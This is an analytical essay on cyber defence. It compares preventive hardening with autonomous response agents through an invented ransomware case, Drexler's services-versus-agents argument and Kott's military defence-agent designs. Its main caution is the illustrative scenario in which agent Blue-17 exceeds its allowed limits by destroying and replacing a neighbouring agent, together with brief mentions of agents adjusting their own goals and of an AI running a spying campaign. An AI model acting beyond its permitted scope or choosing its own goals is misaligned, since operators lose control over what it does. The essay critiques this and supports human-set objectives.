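# Preventive hardening and active response in cyber defence, and how much autonomy each needs

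## How attacks on computer systems unfold and where defenders can intervene

Cyber defence means keeping intruders from stealing, altering or disabling what computers store and run. Defenders do this in three broad ways. Preventive hardening means changing a system before an attack so that it has fewer weaknesses or each one gives an attacker less. Active response means detecting an attack in progress and acting against it on the defender's own machines. The third way is to act on the attacker, by disrupting their equipment or by deterrence, which aims to persuade them in advance that an attack would fail or leave them worse off. Ordinary companies mostly use the first two, while most action against attackers comes from police forces, intelligence services and militaries.

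AI systems now do part of this work, and attackers use them too. AI tools with narrowly defined tasks can now do much of the hardening. How far does hardening reduce the need for defensive AI systems that adapt and act on their own? Where such systems are still needed, which kind of independence do they require: speed, wide permissions, long running time, or the freedom to choose goals?

### An invented intrusion, stage by stage

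Security specialists usually describe an attack as a series of stages. An influential early version, the "kill chain", came from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin argued that antivirus and intrusion-detection tools concentrated on vulnerabilities, that incident response assumed a successful break-in, and that this was not enough against well-funded groups whose campaigns last for years. The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that is widely used today. For company networks, MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and 227 techniques for achieving them. A few of these tactics are enough to follow a typical attack, though real intruders skip, repeat or reorder stages.

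Suppose a freight company, Halden Freight, has 400 employees and a server on the open internet where customers upload shipping documents. Its internal network holds payroll, customer records and the dispatch system that sends drivers their routes. A criminal group plans a ransomware attack, in which it will copy the records, encrypt the company's machines so nobody can use them, and demand money. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest annual study, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

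The group gets in through the upload server, whose software has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use. (NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty software.) An exploit is the method that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the change that removes it. The vendor published a patch three weeks ago, and the group located the flaw by comparing the new version with the old one. Halden has not yet installed the patch, which is not unusual. Help Net Security reported that Verizon found a median time of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 days a year earlier.

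An n-day is a flaw that attackers exploit after the vendor has published a fix, like Halden's. A zero-day is a flaw that they exploit before a fix is available. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group (2026), counts 90 zero-days for 2025. N-days seem to be much more common. The security firm Flashpoint says they make up over 80% of the flaws in its database of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. The problem with n-days is delay in installing the fix. Because zero-days have no fix to install, defenders depend on measures that work without anyone knowing about the particular flaw.

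The group could also have come in with a stolen login. Malware on a dispatcher's home computer might have copied her work password, and a broker might have sold it to the intruders, who would then need no exploit. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

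Halden could have hardened the point of entry by installing the patch, taking the server off the open internet, or asking employees for proof of identity besides the password. A response system could have blocked an address that was probing the server, or refused a login from an unfamiliar country. A leaked password may also provide some warning. Among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had suffered the leak within 95 days of the attack, according to Help Net Security's account of the Verizon data, so a company that watches for its own leaked passwords has a chance to reset them first. Deterrence mostly works before this point. Fear of arrest might have kept the group from trying, and police might have closed the market where the broker sold the password.

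Once the group can reach the server, they need to make it run their code. They send it a file name far longer than the program expects. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (National Academies, 2025) illustrates the kind of error this exploits with a program that sets aside 512 bytes of memory. If the program lets someone write to the 513th byte, the data lands in memory that may belong to something else. If that memory helps control the program, the attacker can influence what runs next and, in the worst case, supply entirely new code. A related error is to keep using memory after releasing it for other uses. Memory safety is the guarantee that a program uses only memory it is entitled to, and only while that memory is valid. Languages such as Java and Rust, unlike C and C++, provide this guarantee by rejecting suspect programs before they run and blocking bad accesses as they happen.

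If the vendor had written the upload program in a memory-safe language, this exploit would have failed whether or not Halden had installed the patch. Other exploits would still have worked. Charrier and colleagues attributed roughly 35% of the zero-days they counted to memory errors. The rest included flaws that let attackers enter commands as ordinary input, and faulty login checks.

Formal verification goes further than memory safety. An engineer specifies precisely what a program must do, and a machine-checked proof establishes that the code does it under every condition the specification covers. The protection therefore depends heavily on the specification. The National Academies committee imagines a service specified to take a line of input, parse it and execute it. A proof could show that the service does exactly this, but the service would still run whatever an attacker typed.

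If the group's code does run, defenders can still respond. Monitoring software might notice that a program for receiving documents has opened a command prompt, and stop it within a second. Most routers and security appliances at the edge of a network run no such software, as Charrier and colleagues point out, so intruders on them are hard to see. Deterrence can do little during the attack, since the group has already decided to go ahead, though police could still cut the attack short by seizing the machine the group uses to send instructions.

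The group now controls one server, with limited rights. In the server's memory they find the password of a maintenance account that has administrator rights across the company. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, treats stealing credentials and gaining higher permissions as separate stages, but here the group does both with one password. They also become harder to detect, because a login with a valid password looks like normal work. The preventive remedy is least privilege, the rule that each user, program and credential gets only the access its task requires, so an account for maintaining one server should give access only to that server. A responder could reset the password, but only if a person or a monitoring tool has noticed something unusual, such as the account being used at three in the morning. An intruder who started with the dispatcher's login would enter at about this point, and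 memory-safe code on the upload server would not have stopped them.

The group uses the maintenance password to connect from the upload server to payroll, from there to the customer records, and then to dispatch. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement. The main preventive measure against it is compartmentalization, which means dividing a system so that an attacker who controls one part gains little access to the rest. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) define compartmentalization for a single program as a policy that separates the program into two or more protection domains, together with the enforcement of that policy while the program runs. For example, an image-processing library can have its own compartment, so that a malicious picture compromises the library and little else. Halden could apply the same idea to its network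 by letting the upload server connect to only one storage folder.

*Case Study* (2023), a paper on securing small devices that run Linux, contrasts measures against particular vulnerabilities with compartments, whose designers assume that unknown flaws always exist. Compartments still have to exchange data, however. Lefeuvre and colleagues call checking everything that crosses a boundary a key problem, because an attacker may otherwise trick a trusted compartment into misusing its privileges, a failure known as the confused deputy.

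A responder who sees the lateral movement would cut the upload server off from everything else. In The Aerospace Corporation's list of defensive tactics, hardening generally takes place before a system goes into operation, while isolation means creating barriers that give the adversary fewer chances of further access. The same barrier can be hardening if Halden built it in January or response if it goes up at ten past three, with the intruders already inside. In the second case, a person or an automated system has to decide to put it up during the attack.

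By four o'clock the group has packed up the customer records and is sending them out of the network. Then it starts encrypting machines. CISA calls these last two stages exfiltration and impact. Hardening from months earlier can still limit the loss, if Halden encrypted its most sensitive records and kept backups on a system that the maintenance account cannot reach. Response can interrupt the transfer, or shut down machines before the encryption reaches them. Shutting them down would also stop the trucks, so the company would lose a day's deliveries to a false alarm at this point.

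Deterrence matters again at the end, because the group attacked for money. Deterrence by denial discourages attacks by making them unlikely to succeed, and good backups contribute to it by making a ransom easier to refuse. Deterrence by punishment threatens to punish attackers afterwards, which normally requires attribution (establishing who carried out or is responsible for the attack). Help Net Security reported Verizon's finding that 69% of ransomware victims did not pay. But ransomware's share of all breaches rose from 44% to 48% in a year, so there is no sign yet that refusals on this scale deter attackers.

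### Services and agents

People could have made every defensive move at Halden, and so could very different kinds of software. A bounded service is an AI system that performs a defined task with limited scope, time and permissions, then stops or waits for the next task. The vendor would be using one if it had a model search the upload program for memory errors and propose patches. The engineer Eric Drexler built a general theory of AI around such services. A goal-directed agent pursues an objective over time and chooses its own intermediate steps. Halden would have one if it told a system to keep intruders out of the network and let it decide what to watch, which passwords to reset and which machines to disconnect.

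The line between them is not perfectly sharp. A patching tool also makes choices, such as which file to open and which test to run. It is still a service because its job ends and its choices stay within limits that someone else has set.

The word "agent" on a security product doesn't reliably show which kind it is. In computer security, the word has long meant a small program that sits on each computer, reports events to a central console and carries out instructions from it. Such a program has no objective to pursue. More recently, AI companies have adopted the word too. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions "AI security agents" that find and fix software flaws. It also describes a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, with no human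 help. The system worked very independently within its task, but the organisers chose the code and the goal, and it had no further goal once the contest was over.

In another example, Patrick Münch, the security chief of the software company Mondoo, told Infosecurity Magazine that he recommended "agentic AI" for closing security gaps. He meant an arrangement in which people stay involved in the decisions, automation carries out the repairs, and a record shows every step. This arrangement is also a bounded service, or a series of them.

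### Four questions about autonomy

Working continuously, acting quickly without asking a person, and pursuing open-ended goals of its own are three properties of a defence that are easy to confuse. A defence's demand for autonomy is how much it must decide without a person, and breaking this into four questions makes it clearer.

- How fast must the defence act without a person? If encryption can spread through Halden in ten minutes, and the engineer on call needs thirty to wake up and log in, something else has to act in between.
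- How wide are its permissions? A rule that can lock one account does limited harm when it misfires. A system that can disconnect any machine can shut the company.
- How long does it run? A scan of one program may take an hour, while monitoring never stops.
- Who sets its objectives? A person may fix both the goal and the steps, or fix only the goal, or leave the system to work out for itself what is worth pursuing.

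A defence can score high on one of these and low on another. For example, software might lock an account after ten wrong passwords in a minute. It acts in a fraction of a second without human approval, so it scores as high as possible on speed. But its permissions cover only one account at a time, and a person wrote the rule and chose its purpose. The rule may stay in force for years, but each use ends at once and doesn't affect the next.

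A year-long threat hunt is nearly the opposite. Hunters search a network's records for an intruder who has set off no alarm. An AI system that did this for Halden would need to read almost everything on the network, would run for months, and would choose its own leads. Halden would still set its objective, which is to find out whether an intruder is there. The system would rarely need to act quickly. If the intruder has been inside since the spring, an engineer can take an afternoon to consider each action it proposes. It also wouldn't need permission to change anything, since it can pass its findings to a person.

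## The case for prevention and bounded services

Most advocates of prevention argue that because AI has made it easy to find and exploit software flaws, defenders should stop competing with attackers one flaw at a time and build software without them. Eric Drexler arrived at a related position by asking whether anyone needs AI systems that have their own goals. The two arguments support each other but have different weaknesses.

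### Removing flaws a class at a time

David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, made the engineers' case in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Microsoft (2026) announced his keynote as "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap". By "rare" he meant flaws in the barriers that other protections depend on, such as encryption, login systems, and the hypervisors that separate one cloud customer's programs from another's. Tens of thousands of vulnerabilities are on record, but attackers put only about 90 exploits a year into use, according to CIO Dive's account of the talk. Google's threat intelligence group counted the same number of zero-days for 2025, so Weston probably meant zero-days. Most intruders bypassed the barriers by stealing passwords or deceiving employees.

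Weston argued that AI is ending this scarcity. Microsoft now handles about nine times as many vulnerabilities a month as it did in March. Its code-scanning system, MDASH, found more than 200 in the kernel of the company's own version of Linux, the core program that controls what all the others may do. An added module then produced proofs of concept, which show that a flaw is real, for 182 of them. Weston said many of these proofs were fully working exploits. He also cited ExploitGym, a benchmark on which about 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities yielded working exploits. This much smaller share suggests that many flaws remain hard to exploit. But even one in six is a serious problem if the number of known flaws grows ninefold.

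"Hand-to-hand combat with attackers will cause us to lose in defense," Weston said, as quoted in IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026). He meant answering each flaw with a patch and each exploit with a new detection rule. Audits, compliance rules and budgets slow companies down in this exchange, but not attackers. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), he called faster patching a reactive strategy too. He would rather use the productivity engineers gain from AI to build software that is secure by construction. For him this means using memory-safe languages and formally verifying the most critical code. Memory-safe languages helped Google cut memory errors from about 75% of its vulnerabilities to under 20%.

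NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* summarises an argument by Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson of New York University. They say that an AI-powered attack can now cost less than a dollar, and that neither guardrails nor automated patching alone can counter attacks that cheap. They want developers to build software from the start with memory-safe languages, formal verification and sandboxing, which restricts what else a program can reach. In *Research Statement*, Johnson explains that careful programming isn't a substitute because developers using C and C++ have to enforce memory safety by hand, and one missed check removes the guarantee for the whole system.

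Galois, which does formal verification work and so has a commercial interest, makes the same case against patching. Its paper *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* presents a patching success as cause for alarm. With help from Claude Mythos and other AI models, Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months. Attackers can run the same search, and Galois argues that they need only one good bug while defenders need to find them all. This is closer to the truth for a single program that faces the internet, but too strong for a whole network. The group that attacked Halden Freight needed a flaw in the upload server, a password with far too many rights, and an open path to dispatch.

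All of these arguments rest on the advantage of removing a whole class of flaws over patching them one at a time. After a patch removes one flaw, the attacker looks for the next. When the defender removes a class of flaws, the defender does the work once, and every attacker who would have relied on that class has to find another way in for each attack.

As an invented example, suppose the vendor of Halden's upload program would have to spend $400,000 to rewrite it in a memory-safe language. Each patch costs the vendor $5,000 to write and test, and costs each of its 1,000 customers $100 in staff time to install. One patch therefore costs $105,000 in total, and the rewrite pays for itself by the fourth memory flaw. AI increases the number of flaws found, which favours the rewrite, and may also make the rewrite cheaper. The think tank IFP (2025) published a proposal to harden critical open-source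 software on the ground that AI could translate unsafe code cheaply. AI also makes patches cheaper to write, which favours patching, but it does less to reduce customers' installation costs.

The same figures may explain why so much unsafe code is still in use. The vendor pays only $5,000 of the cost of each patch, so it would have to avoid 80 patches to recover the cost of the rewrite, while its customers would gain most of the benefit. Weston also named expense as part of the difficulty.

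"Once" is also a slight overstatement. Developers have to keep new code within the same rules for as long as they maintain the program, and attackers who can no longer exploit one class of flaw turn to other ways in. There is a limit to what safer code can prevent because, as Weston himself remarks, most intruders get in through stolen credentials, phishing or other deception. Safer code would not have kept out an intruder with the Halden dispatcher's password.

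This approach is attractive when autonomy is a concern because removing a flaw in advance avoids the need for decisions about it during an attack. The AI system that translates or verifies code works beforehand, on a defined body of code, and engineers can test its output before anyone depends on it.

### Drexler's argument for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extends this way of using AI to every kind of task. He was responding to a common expectation that advanced AI would arrive as a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any task, improve itself and pursue goals in the world. He thought people had surprisingly little reason to build such an agent.

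Drexler argues that buyers would want a general agent for particular results, such as a designed spacecraft, a proved theorem or a disarmed opponent, and that separate AI services could provide each of these. If a service is missing, another service that develops new ones can supply it. He calls the complete collection "comprehensive AI services". Because it can grow to cover any task, it can do whatever a general agent could do, so military and economic competition don't by themselves give anyone a reason to build the agent. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his workshop slides, contrasts agents whose default goals are resources and autonomy with services whose default goal is to complete the task. Separate services can also check one another, since one can propose a design while others criticise or attack it.

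Competition might still force people to hand over decisions because machines are faster. Drexler accepts this for what he calls tactical actions, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, but argues that in strategy quality matters more than speed. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," he writes, and people can choose among the options. A strategy chosen by people can still allow a fast response. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for immediate counterstrikes. Drexler thinks that events requiring a sudden and unforeseen change of strategy would be rare. If one occurred, a leader could quickly choose from a list of good options, or could have already approved a strategy that allowed for great flexibility in an emergency.

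Drexler thinks someone is likely to build a general agent anyway, unless others actively prevent it, and that agent could be hostile. If people have superintelligent services before anyone has superintelligent agents, they can use the services to prepare. "Red teams" would invent attacks and "blue teams" would design defences against them, in simulations deliberately biased in the attackers' favour. People would then deploy the resulting security services in advance, with far more resources than any attacker could gather. The services would keep watch for dangerous capabilities and act to forestall threats. Drexler argues that superintelligence alone would not let an agent take over a world prepared like this.

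Most of that argument concerns physical security. Drexler discusses computers mainly in a parenthesis, where he says that practical operating systems can already offer "mathematically provable, hence unhackable" guarantees and cites seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof. "Unhackable" goes too far, because a proof covers only what its specification covers. Halden's intruders could still have used the maintenance password if the machines had run seL4.

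Drexler's position leaves a great deal of room for active response. He concedes that AI systems should control fast tactical actions, and that surveillance and security measures would have to continue indefinitely. He also allows that crude security measures might require strong interventions. He never claims that a fixed defence, built once and left alone, would be enough. He therefore accepts systems that act quickly, run indefinitely and, to some extent, have broad permissions, but he holds that people should set their objectives.

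### Objections and replies

In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained Drexler's theory on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai asked why there would be a period of unopposed preparation. Dai argued that services good enough to build strong defences would also be good enough to help someone assemble an agent, and that person would have a reason to hurry. Shah replied on Drexler's behalf that the agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai answered that ordinary policing and military defence would then be enough, and Drexler wouldn't have needed to describe special preparations against agents.

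Dai seems to have the stronger argument. Drexler argues that services would have a head start because AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs and services would not, but he doesn't show how long it would last. Cyber defenders have no such head start now. Attackers and defenders already use AI to find flaws, and defenders have a lot of old code to repair while the attacks continue.

Dai also described how someone could take a shortcut to an agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call this an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and a person could still inspect each plan. But Dai was imagining a builder who removes the inspection to save time. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents,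 and warns that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

The part of the discussion closest to cyber defence was about policing. Shah pointed out that monitoring surveillance for rule-breaking is a bounded task that people are already automating. Dai asked whether some threats would evade the surveillance and so still require "agential police". Shah answered that designers could break police work into subtasks, none of which looks like the work of an agent. At Halden, for example, one service might flag the odd use of the maintenance account, another list every machine the account had touched, and a third draft possible responses for an engineer.

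This is plausible, since security teams already divide the work in much the same way. However, every handover takes time, and an intruder who changes methods may do something that no single service is designed to detect. Shah also expected that once developers could build well-integrated systems, these would outperform collections of services at most tasks, because in deep learning a system trained on a whole task has tended to beat one assembled from parts. He still thought it reasonable to predict that such systems would specialise in bounded tasks. If so, Drexler could be wrong about modular design and still be mostly right about goals.

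The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will remove people from the process. He relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software cannot make the system more than twice as fast, and a rival who removes the person will win. People who stay on to check the software's work lose their skills and start approving whatever they see. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. From about 2007, he writes, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

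Gwern and Drexler disagree less about speed than it appears. Gwern criticises AI that only advises, while Drexler's services may act, and Drexler gives trading as an example of a task to hand over. Amdahl's law even gives Drexler some support. If software takes one minute to propose cutting off a server and an engineer takes thirty to approve it, the engineer causes nearly all of the delay, and the pressure to remove the engineer is strong. But suppose Halden revises its security policy every three months and its managers spend one week of that time choosing among options. Removing the managers would shorten the cycle by about 8%, a small gain for giving up control of the company's priorities.

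The loss of skill is harder to answer. A manager who picks from a list of supposedly excellent options has to be able to recognise a bad one. Drexler would have rival services criticise each other's proposals, which should catch some errors but won't help much if the manager has stopped reading the criticisms. In chess, according to Gwern, the humans ended up mostly preparing opening moves in advance, which resembles the division of labour Drexler recommends. But the comparison is limited because everyone in chess agrees on what counts as winning, whereas Halden's managers may disagree about whether customer records matter more than a day's deliveries.

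A more recent version of the objection is that customers have already chosen agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler thought that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. These two views are compatible up to a point, because a customer who buys an agent usually wants it to choose the steps of an assigned task, but not the task itself. But the supplement also claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. Drexler's argument about incentives doesn't answer this claim, because it concerns what people have reason to build, and developers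 may not get what they set out to build.

### An intrusion that lasts for hours

Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy works best when urgent decisions have modest stakes and the most important ones can wait. Suppose the intruders at Halden are active from ten at night until four in the morning. Some of the decisions that night are easy to sort. Software can act in under a second to stop the upload program from opening a command prompt, and a mistake would do very little harm. Managers can decide later whether to pay a ransom.

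Disconnecting the dispatch system fits neither description. Once encryption starts, a person or an automated system has to disconnect it within minutes, and doing so stops the trucks. Halden faces another difficult decision at eleven, when the first alarm goes off. It could throw the intruders out at once, or watch them for an hour to learn which accounts they control. The group may return through an account that nobody knew about if Halden acts too early, and will have copied the records if Halden waits too long.

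Drexler's nuclear example suggests a way of handling the dispatch decision. Halden's managers could decide in January that software may disconnect dispatch whenever three machines begin encrypting files within a minute, and accept losing a day's deliveries if the alarm is false. The software would then act immediately on a choice that people had already made. This works for situations the managers foresaw, but for others Drexler relies on people choosing quickly from a list of options. That is realistic at eleven at night if the engineer on call is awake, but much less so at three in the morning, when encryption could spread before she had logged in. Sudden, unforeseen changes of strategy may be rare for governments, as Drexler says, but they are probably less rare in network defence, where intruders look for situations that the defenders' rules don't cover.

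Small decisions can also add up over six hours. Software with permission to lock accounts and isolate single machines might do so 200 times in a night. Each action could be within its permissions, but together they could protect payroll at the expense of dispatch, a priority nobody at Halden had chosen. Halden can reduce this risk by ranking its systems in advance and requiring a person's approval after, say, the tenth machine.

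Even then, the software would be a goal-directed agent for that night, choosing its own steps for hours at a time to pursue an objective Halden had given it. Drexler's theory allows this, since he counts "stable, task-focused agents" among the services. His distinction therefore still works as a rule about who sets the objectives and limits, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will make every important decision during an intrusion.

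## The case for continuous response by adaptive agents

Supporters of continuous response think a night like Halden's is bound to come, and that defenders should prepare for it first. They want software that stays on the network, watches for intruders and changes its tactics when the intruders change theirs. They have four main arguments: some intrusions will always succeed, intruders change their methods, attacks move faster than people can decide, and old systems will stay in use. People often treat these as a single argument, although each supports a different kind of autonomy.

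### Some intrusions will succeed

Alexander Kott, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, argues from experience in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) that malware is likely to get into even well-protected systems, and he sees no reason to expect this to change. Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, build the same assumption into the term "cyber resilience", which covers how well a system resists a break-in and how well it recovers and adapts afterwards. *Six Potential Game-Changers in Cyber Security* (2015) considers it unlikely that engineers can build practically invulnerable systems "consistently and economically", and suggests moving a significant part of the design effort from removing vulnerabilities to resilience.

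Some invented figures show why the argument is strong. Suppose Halden has 40 ways in, counting servers, accounts and suppliers' connections, and each has a 99% chance of keeping intruders out for a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all 40 hold is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so an intruder gets in about one year in three. Improving each to 99.9% would cut the yearly risk to about 4%, but Halden would still be more likely than not to have an intrusion over twenty years.

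Nobody knows when an intruder will come, which is a good reason for a defence that runs all the time. It does not establish how fast the defence must act or whether software should choose the response, since an alarm that wakes an engineer would meet this need. Advocates of prevention reply that compartments and least privilege limit what an intruder gains, and that people can handle the remaining intrusions if there are few enough.

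### Intruders change their methods

A fixed defence may work until the attacker learns to get around it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI attackers will adjust when they meet a security measure, and will use a system's ordinary functions to look like legitimate users. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) presents a defensive system designed to counter this kind of intruder, which gets an equivalent password when a stolen one stops working and logs in again with the same password when defenders cut the connection. A simple rule that ends suspicious sessions could keep ending this intruder's sessions all night, because it doesn't record that it has failed. At Halden, a person or a program would have to notice the pattern and lock the maintenance account instead.

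Defences also decay over months. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, makes this point about the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A manufacturer establishes that a product meets this requirement once, and again only after a substantial modification. If an AI tool finds a flaw a week later, the certified product becomes exploitable even though nobody has changed it. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that security must become "continuous and agent-operated". He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he works for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents. But he prefers "automated" to "autonomous", and proposes a partnership between agents and people.

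A bounded service can handle slow decay by testing and updating every week, without becoming a long-running agent. An intruder who switches routes during an attack is a better reason to use adaptive software. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes scripted agents, which carry out a fixed sequence of actions, from planning agents, which work out a sequence from their goals and the current state of the network. Responding to such an intruder requires the freedom to choose steps, which planning agents have. Their objective can stay the same however often the intruder changes route, because Halden still wants the intruder kept out of payroll.

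Several agents can share the choice of steps. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each agent a single stage of defence or a narrow part of one, which leaves it fewer possible actions and makes it easier to train. Adaptive defenders may also become less effective over time if attackers study their behaviour and adapt to it. Boboila and colleagues leave out such attackers and call this an open problem.

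Advocates of prevention reply that changing methods helps an attacker only if another method works. A memory-safe upload program blocks every exploit that needs a memory error, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Attacks outrun human decisions

Intruders now take 29 minutes on average to get from their first access to a second machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to figures that Boboila and colleagues cite. At those speeds, Halden's on-call engineer would often log in too late. Attackers are also using AI to reduce the delays caused by waiting for their own human operators. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI system did 80 to 90% of the work against about thirty targets, and people stepped in at only four to six points.

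Most large organisations already use software to detect suspicious events and carry out responses, but analysts still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. Boboila and colleagues want to automate those decisions.

The argument strongly supports fast response and permissions wide enough to stop an intruder, but it supports adaptive reasoning less because reasoning takes time. BlueSTAR responds quickly by applying fixed rules in order of priority, starting with threats to physical equipment. Its language model runs in the background, at least one cycle behind the rules. Kott similarly expects an agent to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules when it has no time to deliberate. Defence against faster attacks therefore depends more on choices that people made beforehand.

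Some actions are also too risky to take quickly. A network's main administrator password may be stored in services, scheduled tasks and saved sessions on many machines, and nobody can reliably find every copy before changing it. Boboila and colleagues conclude that no autonomous system can safely reset that password during an attack. Their agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, and here it should restrict the account and refer the problem to a person.

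Advocates of prevention can answer that a barrier already in place needs no decision, and that people can authorise other urgent actions in advance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, would set the level of autonomy separately for each kind of action, based on its consequences, reversibility, urgency and exposure to attackers, and on how easily someone can check the result. People would keep authority over the system's goals and the power to stop it.

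### A defender cut off from its operators

The argument from speed is strongest when a defensive system cannot reach anyone for hours, because no human decision can then arrive in time. Kott's programme concerns this case. It began in a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019 and drew on scientists from 11 countries, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). The group proposed a system called an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), and Kott later edited a book on the subject.

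Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, imagine a military vehicle, ship or drone with malware already on at least one of its computers. The enemy is jamming its radio, or it is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. If there is a crew, they probably have neither the skill nor the time to fight malware. The agent has to do the following:

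- Sensing: it collects data about the computers and about itself, and compares them with patterns it has learned to recognise as trouble.
- Planning: it proposes responses from a repertoire, then selects one that fits its goals and the technical constraints.
- Acting: it carries out the plan, checks whether each step worked, and adjusts the plan if not.
- Learning: it uses the results to improve, because enemy malware keeps changing.

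The agent can also consult other agents or its commanders when a channel is open. It has to hide, since the malware may try to destroy it.

An appendix describes how one agent, Blue-17, responds during 28 seconds of an invented attack, with timings that are only illustrative. Blue-17 detects suspicious activity almost at once and asks its command post for instructions. After three seconds without an answer, it asks two neighbouring agents, and at twelve seconds it isolates the malware on its own. A reply from one neighbour, Blue-23, arrives at 23 seconds with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the enemy has taken over Blue-23, quarantines it, and replaces it with a fresh copy of itself.

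This ending is worrying. Elsewhere, Kott and colleagues allow an agent to take destructive actions only on its own computer, and to copy itself only under exceptional conditions. In the story, half a minute of poor communication is enough for Blue-17 to exceed these limits. An enemy who could forge a bad reply might use the same rule to make one healthy agent destroy another.

Loss of contact is still the clearest case for local autonomy. If Halden's engineer is slow to respond, the company can hire a night shift or let software disconnect a machine until she arrives. A drone in flight cannot safely shut down and wait, and if its radio is jammed, decisions must be made on board or not at all. This situation can therefore justify fast action, wide permissions, long running time and free choice of steps all at once.

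Continuous response does not require the agent to choose its own objectives, because people can set the mission and the rules of engagement before departure. Kott thinks a supervisor who interfered with individual actions would probably do harm, like a passenger grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. He wants supervisors to change the agent's goals and constraints deliberately, when they are in contact. However, he includes a component for "goals modification" in the learning function, which may leave the agent some room to adjust its own goals. The mission could also change during a long period without contact, and the agent would then have to interpret instructions that no longer fit. Its commanders can prepare for this with fallback orders, such as protecting navigation before cargo and returning to base.

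Ordinary companies are seldom so isolated. Halden can telephone its engineer even if the intruders have cut the network. Advocates of prevention can add that a cut-off vehicle needs hardening more than most systems do, since it cannot download a patch either. Kott treats prevention and active response as compatible. In *Cyber Resilience*, Kott, Golan and colleagues (2022) class both provably sound design and a built-in agent as "resilience by design", because both work from inside the system. They recommend combining this with "resilience by intervention", which is help from outside.

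### Old systems will stay in use

Suppose Halden bought its dispatch system fifteen years ago from a company that has since closed, and nobody is going to rewrite it this year. Zhuo and colleagues point out that some infrastructure depends on barely maintained parts, such as embedded systems and niche web services. Many were once too obscure to be worth an attacker's time, but AI makes it much less work to develop an exploit for a rare system. Armed forces have a similar problem. Kott and colleagues cite US government auditors, who found that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission.

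While such systems remain in use, something has to monitor them, and it may need permission to disconnect them. The argument therefore supports giving the monitor a long running time and fairly wide permissions. It gives weaker support to agents like Kott's, which must be able to observe and influence every computer they protect, because an old dispatch system may not be able to run one. Halden might do better with a filter in front of the system that lets through only the few commands the system needs. Advocates of prevention also propose this, and they hope AI can translate old code sooner than people used to expect.

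An organisation facing all these problems at once might reasonably want an agent that runs continuously, acts within seconds, can disconnect important machines and plans its own steps. It would still have no reason to let the agent decide what is worth protecting.

### Training agents to attack

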